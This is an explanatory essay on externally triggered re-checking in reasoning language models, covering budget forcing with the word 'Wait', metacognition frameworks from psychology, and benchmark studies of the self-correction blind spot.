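# Externally Triggered Re-checking and the Self-Initiation Condition on Self-Monitoring

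## Re-checking, monitoring and the question of who starts it

Externally triggered re-checking occurs when something outside a language model makes it go back over an answer it was about to give. The simplest way to trigger it is to add the word "Wait" where the model would have finished. The model then often finds and corrects a mistake. Psychologists call it self-monitoring when people go back over a sum and catch a slip. It is less clear whether that term fits a model that looked again only because somebody made it do so.

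In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked their model, s1-32B, how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model went through the word letter by letter and counted an r in first place, none in the next five places, and a second r in seventh place. It then took y to be the eighth letter, missing the third r, and so counted two.

At that point the model was about to close its working and give two as its answer. The researchers' software blocked the ending and put "Wait" into the text instead. The model carried on from that word with a comma and a proposal to re-read the question. It spelled the word out again and counted three. Its final response called the earlier answer incorrect and blamed "a quick reading of the word". (This is a poor diagnosis. The first pass was not especially quick, since it went one letter at a time, but it skipped a letter.)

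### How outside text gets into a model's working

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The network computes a probability for every possible next token from the whole text so far. Software picks a likely one, adds it to the end, and feeds the longer text back in. This loop produces everything the model writes, including both counts of the letters in "raspberry".

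s1-32B is a reasoning model, meaning a language model whose developers have trained it to write a long working-out before its answer. The text of that working-out is the reasoning trace. To make s1-32B, Muennighoff and colleagues took an existing model and trained it further to predict the next token on 1,000 questions, each with a trace and an answer from one of Google's Gemini models.

A special marker, the end-of-thinking token, separates the trace from the answer. Like any other token, it can come up at any step, and the model "tries to stop" only in the sense that this marker has come up next. The software can refuse the marker and add something else, as it did with "raspberry". It can also add the marker early, which makes the model answer with what it has so far. Muennighoff and colleagues use both techniques and call them budget forcing, because they are meant to control how much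 computation goes into a question. Lengthening the trace by refusing the marker raised the model's accuracy on competition mathematics.

The insertion works because the network receives a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in the trace marks which tokens the model generated and which ones somebody else inserted. Once "Wait" appears after the count of two, it is part of the text the model has to continue.

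Anyone who runs the software can insert far more than one word into a model's reasoning trace. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) describes experiments that gave models altered traces to continue from. Some traces were the model's own, and others came from a different model working on the same problem. The models detected the alterations about equally well in both cases, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. They therefore seem to notice tampering through a general sense of when reasoning looks abnormal, rather than through familiarity with their own reasoning.

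### Monitoring and control

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide a thinking system into two levels. The object-level does the task, and the meta-level holds a model of what the object-level is doing. The object-level has no model of the meta-level. In monitoring, information flows from the object-level to the meta-level, which Nelson and Narens compare to listening to a telephone handset. In control, the meta-level changes what the object-level does, which they compare to speaking into the handset. Control can start an action, keep it going or end it.

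A student revising for an exam might look up from a list of foreign words and judge that she will remember a certain one tomorrow. That judgment is monitoring, and dropping the word from her list because of it is control.

Her judgment may be badly wrong and still count as monitoring. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people were told to study each item until they were sure they would get it right on a later recall test, but they recalled 49 percent of the items. It matters for the framework that a system can use information about itself, even poor information, to change its behavior.

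Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens treat monitoring as a logically separate component because control alone returns no information. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a test for language models built on their framework, describes both cases. A system may receive information about its accuracy and do nothing with it. It may also apply a blanket policy regardless of whether its outputs are correct, which is control without monitoring.

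The software that inserted "Wait" into the raspberry trace followed a blanket policy of this kind, so it would have added the same word after a correct count of three. A trigger is whatever starts an episode of re-checking, and a blind trigger is one that fires at a set point whether or not there is an error. If any monitoring took place in the raspberry case, it happened in the model, after the trigger had fired.

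Researchers on language models use the psychological terms loosely. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no clear definition of metacognition (the usual name for monitoring and control together) for these models. They note that many papers use the word for any simple reflection on an output followed by a revision. By that usage, the raspberry recount qualifies as metacognition without further argument.

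Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, count monitoring as metacognitive only when the system can then use what it has tracked for evaluation or control. They also insist that the term should not imply conscious introspection. Monitoring, in this sense, is obtaining information about how one's own processing is going, and control is using that information to continue, stop, redo or change the processing. A system could do both without experiencing anything.

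### Starting, carrying out and ending a re-check

By these definitions, the raspberry recount looks like self-monitoring. The second count yields the information that the first was one short, and the model changes its answer accordingly. Muennighoff and colleagues write that the inserted word led the model "to self-correct its answer".

But without the insertion, the model would have stopped and answered two, so any monitoring that went on during the recount did not start it. Someone who thinks this rules out self-monitoring is relying on a further requirement, the self-initiation condition, under which a process counts as self-monitoring only if the system itself starts and regulates it.

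The self-initiation condition combines questions that can have different answers. For any re-check, it helps to ask separately who starts it, who carries it out, and who decides when it ends. These questions correspond roughly to the three things that control can do in Nelson and Narens's account.

For "raspberry", the software started the re-check by inserting "Wait", and s1-32B carried it out, generating every token after that, including the letters and the count. It is harder to say which of them ended the re-check, because the model writes until it produces the end-of-thinking marker again, and the software then either accepts the marker or blocks it once more. Muennighoff and colleagues tried blocking it two, four and six times.

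Other set-ups divide the work differently. In *SOMA* (2026), a second model monitors the trace and inserts a reminder when it detects enough signs of a specified behavior, but the reasoning model decides how to respond. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a control program that prompts a model to assess its chances before it attempts a problem and to assess its answer after each attempt. A learned rule then determines whether to stop, try again or combine several attempts. Because the model supplies the assessments but the rule does the starting and stopping, whether this counts as self-monitoring depends partly on whether the rule is part of the system.

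Most of the disagreement is about who starts the re-check, and Nelson and Narens offer some support for giving this special weight. They write that some memory searches are self-directed because the person sets up the cues that begin them, for instance by going through the alphabet in the hope that a first letter will bring back a name. They assume that the search then runs automatically. If the same holds for re-checking, the raspberry recount lacks the part that would have made it self-directed. The parallel is loose, though, because searching for a forgotten name differs from checking an answer already given.

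"Wait" prompts a check whether or not the model has noticed anything wrong, but that can hardly be the whole objection to it, because sensible human checking can work the same way. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, quotes the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio on climbers who double-check their equipment. A climber who double-checked only after making an error would already have to be sensitive to the error, which by assumption she has not detected. The sensible policy is to check every time. The climber's routine differs from the researchers' software in being her own, and anyone who defends the self-initiation condition has to explain why that should matter so much.

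Nor does the fact that the model was about to stop show that it had no information about its mistake. Agolli separates three things that are easy to run together:

- information that a system contains, in the sense that someone examining its internal states could in principle recover it
- information that it uses in settling which conclusions to reach and keep
- information available to its self-assessment, meaning that it shapes the system's judgments about whether its conclusions are justified

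The network may have contained some sign that the count of two was off when the end-of-thinking marker came up, without that sign affecting whether the trace ended. Or there may have been no such sign until the model spelled the word out again. The raspberry trace is compatible with both possibilities because it records only what the model wrote.

### Why it matters for claims about self-awareness

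Some researchers treat the detection of one's own errors as a minimal form of self-awareness, or at least as good evidence of it. *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) distinguishes two meanings of consciousness. The first is that information becomes available throughout a system, so that the system can report it and act on it. The second is self-monitoring, in which a system obtains information about its own processing. The paper calls error detection "a particularly clear example" of self-monitoring, and suggests that a machine with both capacities would behave as though it were conscious.

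Their definition of self-monitoring does not specify who starts it, but in their examples of error detection nobody prompts the person. Electrical error signals appear in the brain just after a wrong response, before any feedback, and one of them occurs in one-year-old infants. Typists slow down after a mistake even when they have not consciously noticed it. In the raspberry trace, the model miscounted and went straight on to its answer, with no comparable reaction to the error.

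In a letter to *Science*, Olivia Carter and six colleagues disputed the link to consciousness, objecting that neither capacity is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience. Dehaene and colleagues replied that this begs the question, since experience may be nothing more than such processing. The raspberry puzzle does not depend on settling that dispute, because someone who doubts that self-monitoring brings any experience with it can still ask which systems monitor themselves. Researchers who study animal minds are in a similar position. *The comparative psychology of uncertainty monitoring and metacognition* (2004), which reviews work on humans, monkeys and a dolphin, presents research on whether animals track their own uncertainty as a possible extension of the study of animal self-awareness.

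In *AI Awareness*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider what starts a re-check when they assess language models. Their review sets consciousness aside and treats awareness as a measurable capacity, with metacognition as one of its four forms and self-correction as an exercise of metacognition. They regard the need for an outside prompt or trigger as a core limitation of many self-correction methods, and they describe the unprompted self-correction of newer reasoning models as "another level of metacognition". They therefore rank prompted re-checking lower, whereas the self-initiation condition does not count it as self-monitoring at all.

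Forcing a model to re-check by blocking its end-of-thinking marker takes only a few lines of code. If a forced re-check is enough for self-monitoring, and self-monitoring is enough for minimal self-awareness, then anyone running a suitable reasoning model can switch that self-awareness on or off by adding or deleting those lines, which would be strange. If a forced re-check is not enough, then experiments that make a model look again cannot by themselves show that it monitors itself. Researchers would have to study spontaneous re-checking, which no inserted text or outside rule sets off, and there it is much harder to tell what started the check.

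## How budget forcing makes a model re-check, and what it gains

In the raspberry recount, budget forcing corrected one answer. Muennighoff and colleagues ran it on sets of test questions to see whether it raises accuracy more generally, and other researchers have since tried it on other models.

### The procedure and the main result

s1-32B started out as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model that did not write long traces. The researchers collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and filtered them down to 1,000 that were hard, varied and cleanly formatted. Further training on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

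The forcing happens after training, when the model is answering a new question. The software replaces the end-of-thinking token with "Wait", as in the "raspberry" example. It does this two, four or six times, depending on the setting, then leaves the next end-of-thinking token in place so that the model gives its answer.

The best-known result comes from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The original Qwen model solved 8 of them (26.7 percent). Training on the 1,000 examples raised this to 15 (50.0 percent), and budget forcing added two more, for a total of 17 (56.7 percent).

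A difference of two problems is weak evidence. Muennighoff and colleagues give confidence intervals for some comparisons between differently trained versions of the model on the same 30 problems. One version solved one more problem than s1-32B, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from 13 percentage points worse to 20 points better.

The other two tests were MATH500, which has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 doctoral-level science questions. With budget forcing, the reported scores rose from 92.6 to 93.0 percent on MATH500 and from 56.6 to 59.6 percent on GPQA Diamond. But part of this improvement came from capping the trace at about 30,000 tokens, which made the model give its best guess when it was stuck in a loop. The cap alone raised the scores to 93.0 and 57.6 percent. Compared with the capped runs, "Wait" gained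 nothing on MATH500 and four questions on GPQA Diamond.

### Which word, and whether any word

The researchers also tried different words, and tried blocking the ending without adding anything. In each case they blocked it twice.

| What the software added | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending not blocked | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
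| "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Making the model continue without appending a word did not help on AIME and lowered the other two scores, by 14 questions on MATH500 and five on GPQA Diamond. The GPQA Diamond difference could easily be chance. Still, these results give no sign that extra length helps by itself.

"Wait" came out best, but its whole lead over "Hmm" is one AIME problem. (It is also one problem short of the 56.7 percent in the main result, which took more than two blocked endings.)

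Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, compared the same words with much less noise. They used three small models (1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters) already trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They ran each AIME problem 64 times and each question from the other tests six to sixteen times. With up to three blocked endings, "Wait" and "Hmm" differed by less than one point in all fifteen combinations of model and test. "Alternatively" was usually worse, once by five points.

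They then replaced "Wait" with a new token that had no meaning in any language. The token started with a copy of the numbers that represent "Wait" inside the network, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusted only that copy. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the new token beat "Wait" by three to nine points.

### Whether the gains carry over to other models

In these three models, "Wait" raised accuracy on the easier tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the gains over no forcing were 2.1, 2.9 and 6.5 points, from the smallest model to the largest. On MATH500 they were 1.3, 2.8 and 6.5. On AIME 2024 only the largest model gained clearly, by 2.7 points, and on AIME 2025 no model gained a full point. This is almost the reverse of the s1 result, where accuracy improved on AIME and stayed about the same on MATH500.

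The AIME figures may understate what forcing can do. The smallest model's AIME output averaged close to 8,000 tokens, and the limit was 8,192, so many traces probably reached the limit before the model tried to stop, leaving the software no ending to block.

How answers are marked can determine whether "Wait" appears to help. Ringel and colleagues first used a program that looks for the answer inside a prescribed box. On that measure, forcing the smallest model to continue up to three times lowered its GSM8K score from 66.0 to 62.9 percent. When another language model read the answers that the program could not parse, forcing raised the score from 78.1 to 80.1 percent. The forced model got more answers right but put fewer of them in the box.

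In other replications, the gain also depends on the model and the setting. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two of the same small models on five sets of questions. With up to two forced continuations, average accuracy across the five sets was about 7 percent higher than without forcing for one model and 9 percent higher for the other. *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a blog post by Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul for the 2026 ICLR conference, covers other model families, models without reasoning training, and other keywords. It reports that budget forcing helps in some cases but not in others.

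### What happens when the software keeps blocking

s1-32B's improvement on AIME levelled off by the sixth time it was blocked from ending its reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking too often can send the model into repetitive loops instead of further reasoning. They suggest rotating through different words or penalising repetition as possible remedies.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, went through the published s1 outputs one "Wait" at a time, up to seven. Accuracy rose at the fourth and fell at the fifth because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. Before that, accuracy was steady, but some answers still changed. Of two problems, the model solved only the first after one "Wait" and only the second after two. Someone who did not already know the answers could not have known when to stop. Wu also points out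 that most of the upward slope in the s1 graphs comes from runs in which the software cut the trace short, which lowers accuracy at the left-hand end. Adding "Wait" raises accuracy at the right-hand end by a small amount in comparison.

Enough forcing can reduce accuracy below its starting level. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly kept three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output from ending their reasoning. The smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K started at 82.2 percent with an average trace of 385 tokens, rose to 87.3 percent at 1,100 tokens, and fell to 70.3 percent at 15,980. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the other two models, and on all three mathematics tests. Metel and colleagues tested more than 100 forced continuations and found that accuracy peaked at two, the lowest number they tried.

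Larger models show a similar curve. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model different token budgets on GPQA Diamond. Its accuracy rose from 41.4 percent at 2,000 tokens to 55.6 percent at 10,000, then fell to 53.1 percent at 16,000. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites five earlier studies that found that accuracy rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

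Ghosal and colleagues have an explanation that would undercut even the early gains. They picture possible answers as points on a line. The model's answers form a bell curve, and the reward for an answer is another bell curve that peaks at the correct one. Let d be the distance between the two peaks, and let s be the sum of the two variances (the variance of a curve measures how spread out it is). The average reward is then

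(1/√(2πs)) × exp(−d²/(2s)).

Suppose the model's answers cluster tightly, far from the correct one, so that s is smaller than d². Spreading them out raises the average reward because some now land near the correct answer. The average reward peaks when s equals d² and falls with any further spread. Throughout, d stays the same, so the model's aim does not improve.

To test this, the researchers sampled several final answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers disagree more. On GSM8K, the smallest model's entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. They conclude that the early gains are largely an illusion caused by randomness.

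The measurements explain why long forcing hurts, but they explain the early phase less well. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, and a close answer still counts as wrong. Random changes would therefore seldom produce the right answer, and they would mostly hurt a model that is already right 82 percent of the time. For accuracy to reach 87 percent, the added text must have changed answers from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

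There is also evidence that the later decline comes from accumulated text rather than from repeated re-checking itself. During forcing, Metel and colleagues let the models refer back only to the question, the first stretch of reasoning and the shortest of the later rounds. After 100 or more rounds, the smaller model was still about 14 percent more accurate than without forcing, and the larger one nearly 10 percent. These figures come from one run per question, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that every extra round simply adds randomness.

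Researchers also disagree about whether the extra tokens would be better used on independent attempts. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, Ghosal and colleagues got better results by having the model write several independent traces and taking the most common answer. *The Sequential Edge* reports the opposite for five open models on three benchmarks. With equal compute, chains that built on earlier attempts beat independent ones in 95.6 percent of configurations. However, that method explicitly has the model refine its earlier attempts, which may work better than only adding "Wait".

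### Taking the word away

In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models need words like "wait" to reason well. They made it almost impossible for models to produce "wait", "hmm", "but", "check", "verify" and a dozen similar words by lowering the scores the software uses to pick the next token. Models write these words on their own, so the experiment tests the words' value without any forcing.

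Three models trained with reinforcement learning produced traces that were 13 to 31 percent shorter, while their accuracy on three mathematics competitions changed by between about −2 and +6 points. But smaller Qwen3 models, trained to imitate the output of stronger ones, lost more than five points on AIME 2024 and more than twelve on AIME 2025.

Some re-checking continued under the ban. In one trace, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false solution and substituted its answer back into both of the original equations, without using any of the forbidden words. In the unrestricted trace for the same problem, it had worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The result is therefore better evidence about the words, and about superfluous re-checking, than about whether models can do without checking.

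### How much of this applies to newer models

The s1 scores date from early 2025, and other models soon surpassed them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B, which is the same size as s1-32B, solved 81.3 percent of the AIME 2024 problems without forcing. A model that already re-checks its work before stopping may gain less from being made to do so again.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) offers some support for this. The researchers made six reasoning models answer at various points along their own, unforced traces and noted whether accuracy had changed. Early steps improved accuracy more often than they reduced it. Later steps mostly left it unchanged, and losses became more common relative to improvements. Much of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked. If the trend continues past the point where a model would naturally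 stop, a forced "Wait" would do little to improve accuracy. That is still a guess, because the study did not force the models to continue.

### Asking for a review in plain language

Before anyone blocked an end-of-thinking token, researchers triggered re-checks more simply, by letting the model finish and then asking it to review its answer. If the request follows every answer, it is a blind trigger, like the automatic "Wait".

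Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models often failed to improve when asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, according to the summary in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026). Stav and colleagues repeated the exercise with five more recent models and found that, taking the five together, a review improved results on every benchmark they used.

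The gains were largest where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In one task, the model had to assign true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula was true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires plugging them in. Asking the models to revisit their answers raised Mistral Large's score from 34.6 to 65.0 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6 to 93.6 percent.

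On other tasks, the benefit was smaller and sometimes absent. Both of those models did slightly worse after a review on a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored lower as a result. The request to review seems to have worked as an order to replace the clue, whether or not it was good.

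An explicit request to re-check is not obviously better than a single word. Besides "Wait" and "Hmm", Ringel and colleagues tried inserting an instruction to critique the previous step and try again. On GSM8K, the instruction lowered the smallest model's accuracy by two points and did not change the middle model's, while "Wait" raised both.

### Re-checking text without a gain

A trigger dependably changes what the model writes next. When Wu added "Wait" to the finished output of four other models and had them continue, the new text often opened with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this". But the answer stayed the same after the first "Wait" in 70 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the model. After the second "Wait", two of the models often repeated their previous response word for word. DeepSeek-V3 did so 87 percent of the time, and a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did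 so 56 percent of the time. The Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 77.8 percent before the first "Wait" and stayed there after both.

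## What the trigger supplies: an occasion, a hint or an instruction

A teacher might tell the whole class to check their sums before handing them in, ask one pupil whether he is sure after spotting a mistake in his book, or ask any pupil who looks doubtful to check again. A pupil who finds his mistake during the general check has detected it himself, but the pupil whose mistake she spotted knows from her question that there is probably something to find.

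Triggers for language models differ in the same way. A blind trigger, such as budget forcing, is like the teacher's request to the whole class. An informed trigger comes from a person or system that has already detected an error. A state-gated trigger comes from an outside rule that fires when a measure of the model's own uncertainty crosses a threshold. One such measure is entropy, which reflects how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens.

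### How much of the monitoring the outsider has done

One way to measure the outsider's share is to divide the rate at which the trigger fires when there is an error by the rate at which it fires when there is none. This gives a likelihood ratio.

For a blind trigger the ratio is 1, because the software adds "Wait" to right and wrong answers alike. The trigger therefore gives no information about whether an answer is right, and the model has to detect any error itself.

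An informed trigger fires only where there is an error, so the ratio has no upper limit. The outsider has already detected the error, and may have located it, before the model does anything. The model still has to work out what is wrong and correct it.

A state-gated trigger can fall anywhere between these, depending on how well the model's uncertainty tracks its mistakes. The information about uncertainty comes from the model, but the outside rule collects it, compares it with a threshold and acts on it. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the rule takes over part of the monitoring and the first step of control.

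This has a slightly odd consequence. The less the outsider knows, the more a successful re-check counts in the model's favor.

Whether a trigger is blind or informed depends on how it is applied, not on its wording. "Wait" is blind if software adds it to every answer and informed if an experimenter adds it only to answers she knows are wrong, although the network receives the same token in both cases.

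The word "Wait" might supply only an occasion, meaning room to go on writing. It might instead work as a hint that something is wrong, or as an instruction to look again or change the answer. Even a blind trigger can work as a hint if the model has learned from its training text that corrections tend to follow "Wait".

An occasion alone does not seem to be enough, since s1-32B gained nothing when the software blocked its ending without adding a word.

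### The same error in two places

Language models often correct a mistake in a user's message but fail to correct the same mistake in their own reply. Tsui (2025) measured this difference in *Self-Correction Bench* by planting identical errors in both places. In one example, the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model corrected the answer to 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when Tsui wrote the error into the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue, it ended its turn without correcting it.

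The self-correction blind spot is the size of this shortfall:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. A blind spot of 0 means the position of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. On grade-school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recovered from 65.2 percent of the errors in the user's message and 1.9 percent of the same errors in its own reply. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 0.971.

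The formula is meant to distinguish errors that a model leaves uncorrected because it doesn't know enough to fix them from errors that it knows enough to fix but doesn't. Dividing by the model's accuracy on users' errors accounts for the mistakes it could not have fixed whether they appeared in the user's text or its own.

Tsui tested 14 open models without reasoning training on 286 trivial questions, 1,313 grade-school problems with a planted mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes a language model had actually made. The average blind spot was 64.5 percent, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 percent. On the grade-school problems, the models' average accuracy with the error in their own reply rose from 18.3 to 79.6 percent, close to the 88.1 percent they reached when the error came from the user. "But" and "However" raised accuracy to 61.1 and 60.2 percent.

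These gains are far larger than those from budget forcing, but "Wait" always followed an error, because every item in the benchmark contains one. Tsui reports no test of "Wait" after a correct answer, in either the main experiments or the appendices. "Wait" is therefore an informed trigger here, although Muennighoff and colleagues used the same word.

A model that took "Wait" as an instruction to discard whatever came before it would lose no points on this benchmark. In 142 of the 286 trivial questions, the model has to pick the larger or smaller of two numbers, so it can correct its answer just by switching to the other number. On the grade-school problems, it has to produce a particular number, so a model that corrects its answer must have reworked at least part of the solution. But even those results don't show whether it would have left a correct solution alone.

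Some evidence suggests that it might not. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes a related intervention that uses the phrase "Wait a minute" and is meant to make models object to users' false statements. The models objected more often, but some of the increases came with more false positives, meaning objections when nothing was wrong.

### Planted errors and real ones

Tsui wrote the errors into the models' replies, and some are mistakes the models would hardly ever make, such as giving C as the letter after A. So the benchmark measures how a model responds to an error in a certain position in the conversation. Tsui limits the claim to conversational role and does not extend it to authorship.

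To test real errors, Tsui collected mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected. The formula doesn't help with these, because selecting only uncorrected mistakes makes accuracy in the model's own reply zero. Tsui instead presented each model with its own mistakes as if they came from a user. The models then corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of them, depending on the model and the set of questions.

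This is a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to correct. In the other 89 to 96 percent of cases, a model may have lacked the knowledge, or the change of position may have failed to bring it out. The figure is not directly comparable with 64.5 percent, which is a relative shortfall rather than a share of errors. Still, it suggests that a trigger that only gets small models to use knowledge they already have would leave many of their errors uncorrected.

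### Where "Wait" gets its effect

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. Tsui counted correction words ("Wait", "But", "However", "Hmm" and a few others) in training datasets. The median example contains none in five ordinary datasets, compared with 30 and 170 in two datasets of reasoning traces. A model trained mostly on polished answers gets few examples of a writer making a mistake and then correcting it.

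To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on 5,306 traces from one of the reasoning collections. The blind spot fell by 76.0 percent on average, and from 0.971 to 0.347 on the grade-school problems. The grade-school drop was mostly due to accuracy on errors in the model's reply, which rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent. A little of it came from accuracy on users' errors, which fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent, because the formula also gives a smaller blind spot when that accuracy falls. Over 98 percent of the traces were not about mathematics, so the training seems to have taught a habit of correcting rather than more arithmetic. Models that developers had already trained for reasoning had a small blind spot or none.

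The word "wait" also seems to come mostly from training text. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked its frequency through the training of open models. OLMo-3 produced it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after its first stage of training and 4.03 times after the next, whose data included reasoning traces. In 18 reinforcement learning runs on models that did not already use the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of the runs. Models can evidently get much better at mathematics without the word, but those trained on many reasoning traces have had plenty of chances to learn what usually follows it.

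Another possible explanation is that "Wait" makes a model treat its own text as somebody else's. People tend to judge their own arguments more strictly when they think someone else made them. Tsui tested this explanation inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The method compares the network's activations (the numbers that represent the text as the network processes it) at the last token of an error in the model's reply with those at the same point when the error is in a user's message. Subtracting the second set from the first and averaging the results gives what Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of this direction while the model processes an error in its own reply makes the activations more like those for a user's error. When Tsui subtracted three times the direction, Llama's accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 1.9 to 25.8 percent.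 Subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 1.9. So the model's failure to correct errors in its reply depends in part on whose turn they appear in.

However, "Wait" hardly moves the internal state along this direction. On the scale where the successful intervention was 3, the word's average effect was 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen. It still improved correction a good deal in both models, so it must work mostly in some other way.

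Tsui concludes that self-correction depends on at least three things: the knowledge to fix the error, which speaker the text is attributed to, and "metacognitive triggering" by words such as "Wait". Direct measurements support the first two. The third is a name for whatever the first two don't explain, and the evidence for it is that "Wait" works without changing the attribution. Tsui guesses that models have learned to associate correction words with re-evaluation. That association would make "Wait" a hint, and the model would not need to have noticed anything beforehand.

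### Whether the word matters at all

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, dispute Tsui's reading of "Wait" and call the word incidental. They planted a false claim in a block marked as the model's own thought and asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they also repeated the claim verbatim in a user message, tool output or a block marked as memory. They counted how often the model named the claim and rejected it.

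Repeating the claim often made a large difference. On math problems, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the claim when it appeared only in the thought block, but did so 60.0 percent of the time when a user's message repeated it. When "Wait" preceded the repeated claim, the rate was 56.7 percent. Across 12 combinations of model and task, the version with "Wait" did better than the version without it in two cases, equally well in two and worse in eight. Each combination had only 30 problems, so most of the individual differences could be chance, but the results show no sign that adding "Wait" helped.

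This is weaker evidence against Tsui than it looks. Chen and colleagues put "Wait" in a user's message, whereas Tsui put it in the model's reply. Every condition in Chen and colleagues' study also included an explicit instruction to audit. A model already told to look for errors may gain little from a hint that there is one.

The experiment does show how much an informed trigger can supply. By repeating exactly the claim that was false, the researchers detected and located the error for the model. Locating it was not enough, since a control that repeated the claim inside the thought block raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Vague warnings were worse than no warning. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-72B that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, explicit rejections fell from 16.7 percent to zero.

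Much of this concerns what models report rather than what they get right. They often reached the correct answer without mentioning the false claim, and moving the claim made no significant difference to final answers. These silent corrections may involve monitoring that the count of explicit rejections misses.

A pointer to an error also has to be accurate. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), models were given their own hints about where an error was. GPT-3.5 corrected 15.5 percent of its errors with these hints and 26.8 percent without them, and a Claude model corrected 12.8 percent with them and 29.1 percent without. A hint about location can therefore reduce correction when it comes from the system that made the error.

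### A mathematical account of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a formal theory of both the blind spot and the effect of "Wait". They describe how a small disturbance in the network's internal state carries over from step to step as a matrix, and take its spectral radius ρ (the size of its largest eigenvalue). Under repeated application, disturbances die away if ρ is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1. The theory holds that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. It also holds that a word corrects the problem exactly when κ, the relative size of the disturbance it causes, exceeds

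(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The two claims conflict. Where the blind spot is supposed to exist, ρ is at least 1 and the threshold is zero or negative, so any word would pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is "vacuous" there. When they apply it to "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot. The proof is also inconsistent, because it derives that κ must be below the threshold and then concludes that κ must be above it.

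Their data are also in doubt, because one table gives an average blind spot of 64.5 percent for four text models, but the individual figures in another table (64.2, 61.5, 9.8 and 7.4) average about 36. The theory also relies on a contrast between errors that arise inside the network and errors that enter as text. Both kinds entered as text in Tsui's experiment, so the theory does not explain the result it was built to explain.

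### A forged report of doubt

Tsui's main results come from planted errors. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested whether models register their own mistakes. Four open models solved math problems and, after every step, gave one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, then located the first wrong step using the reference solution. Theron checked 30 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 28. The analysis covers 2,017 flawed attempts at problems that the models sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

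At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence that they were on track was between 95.1 and 99.9 percent. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and at no more than 1.6 percent of the other three models' errors.

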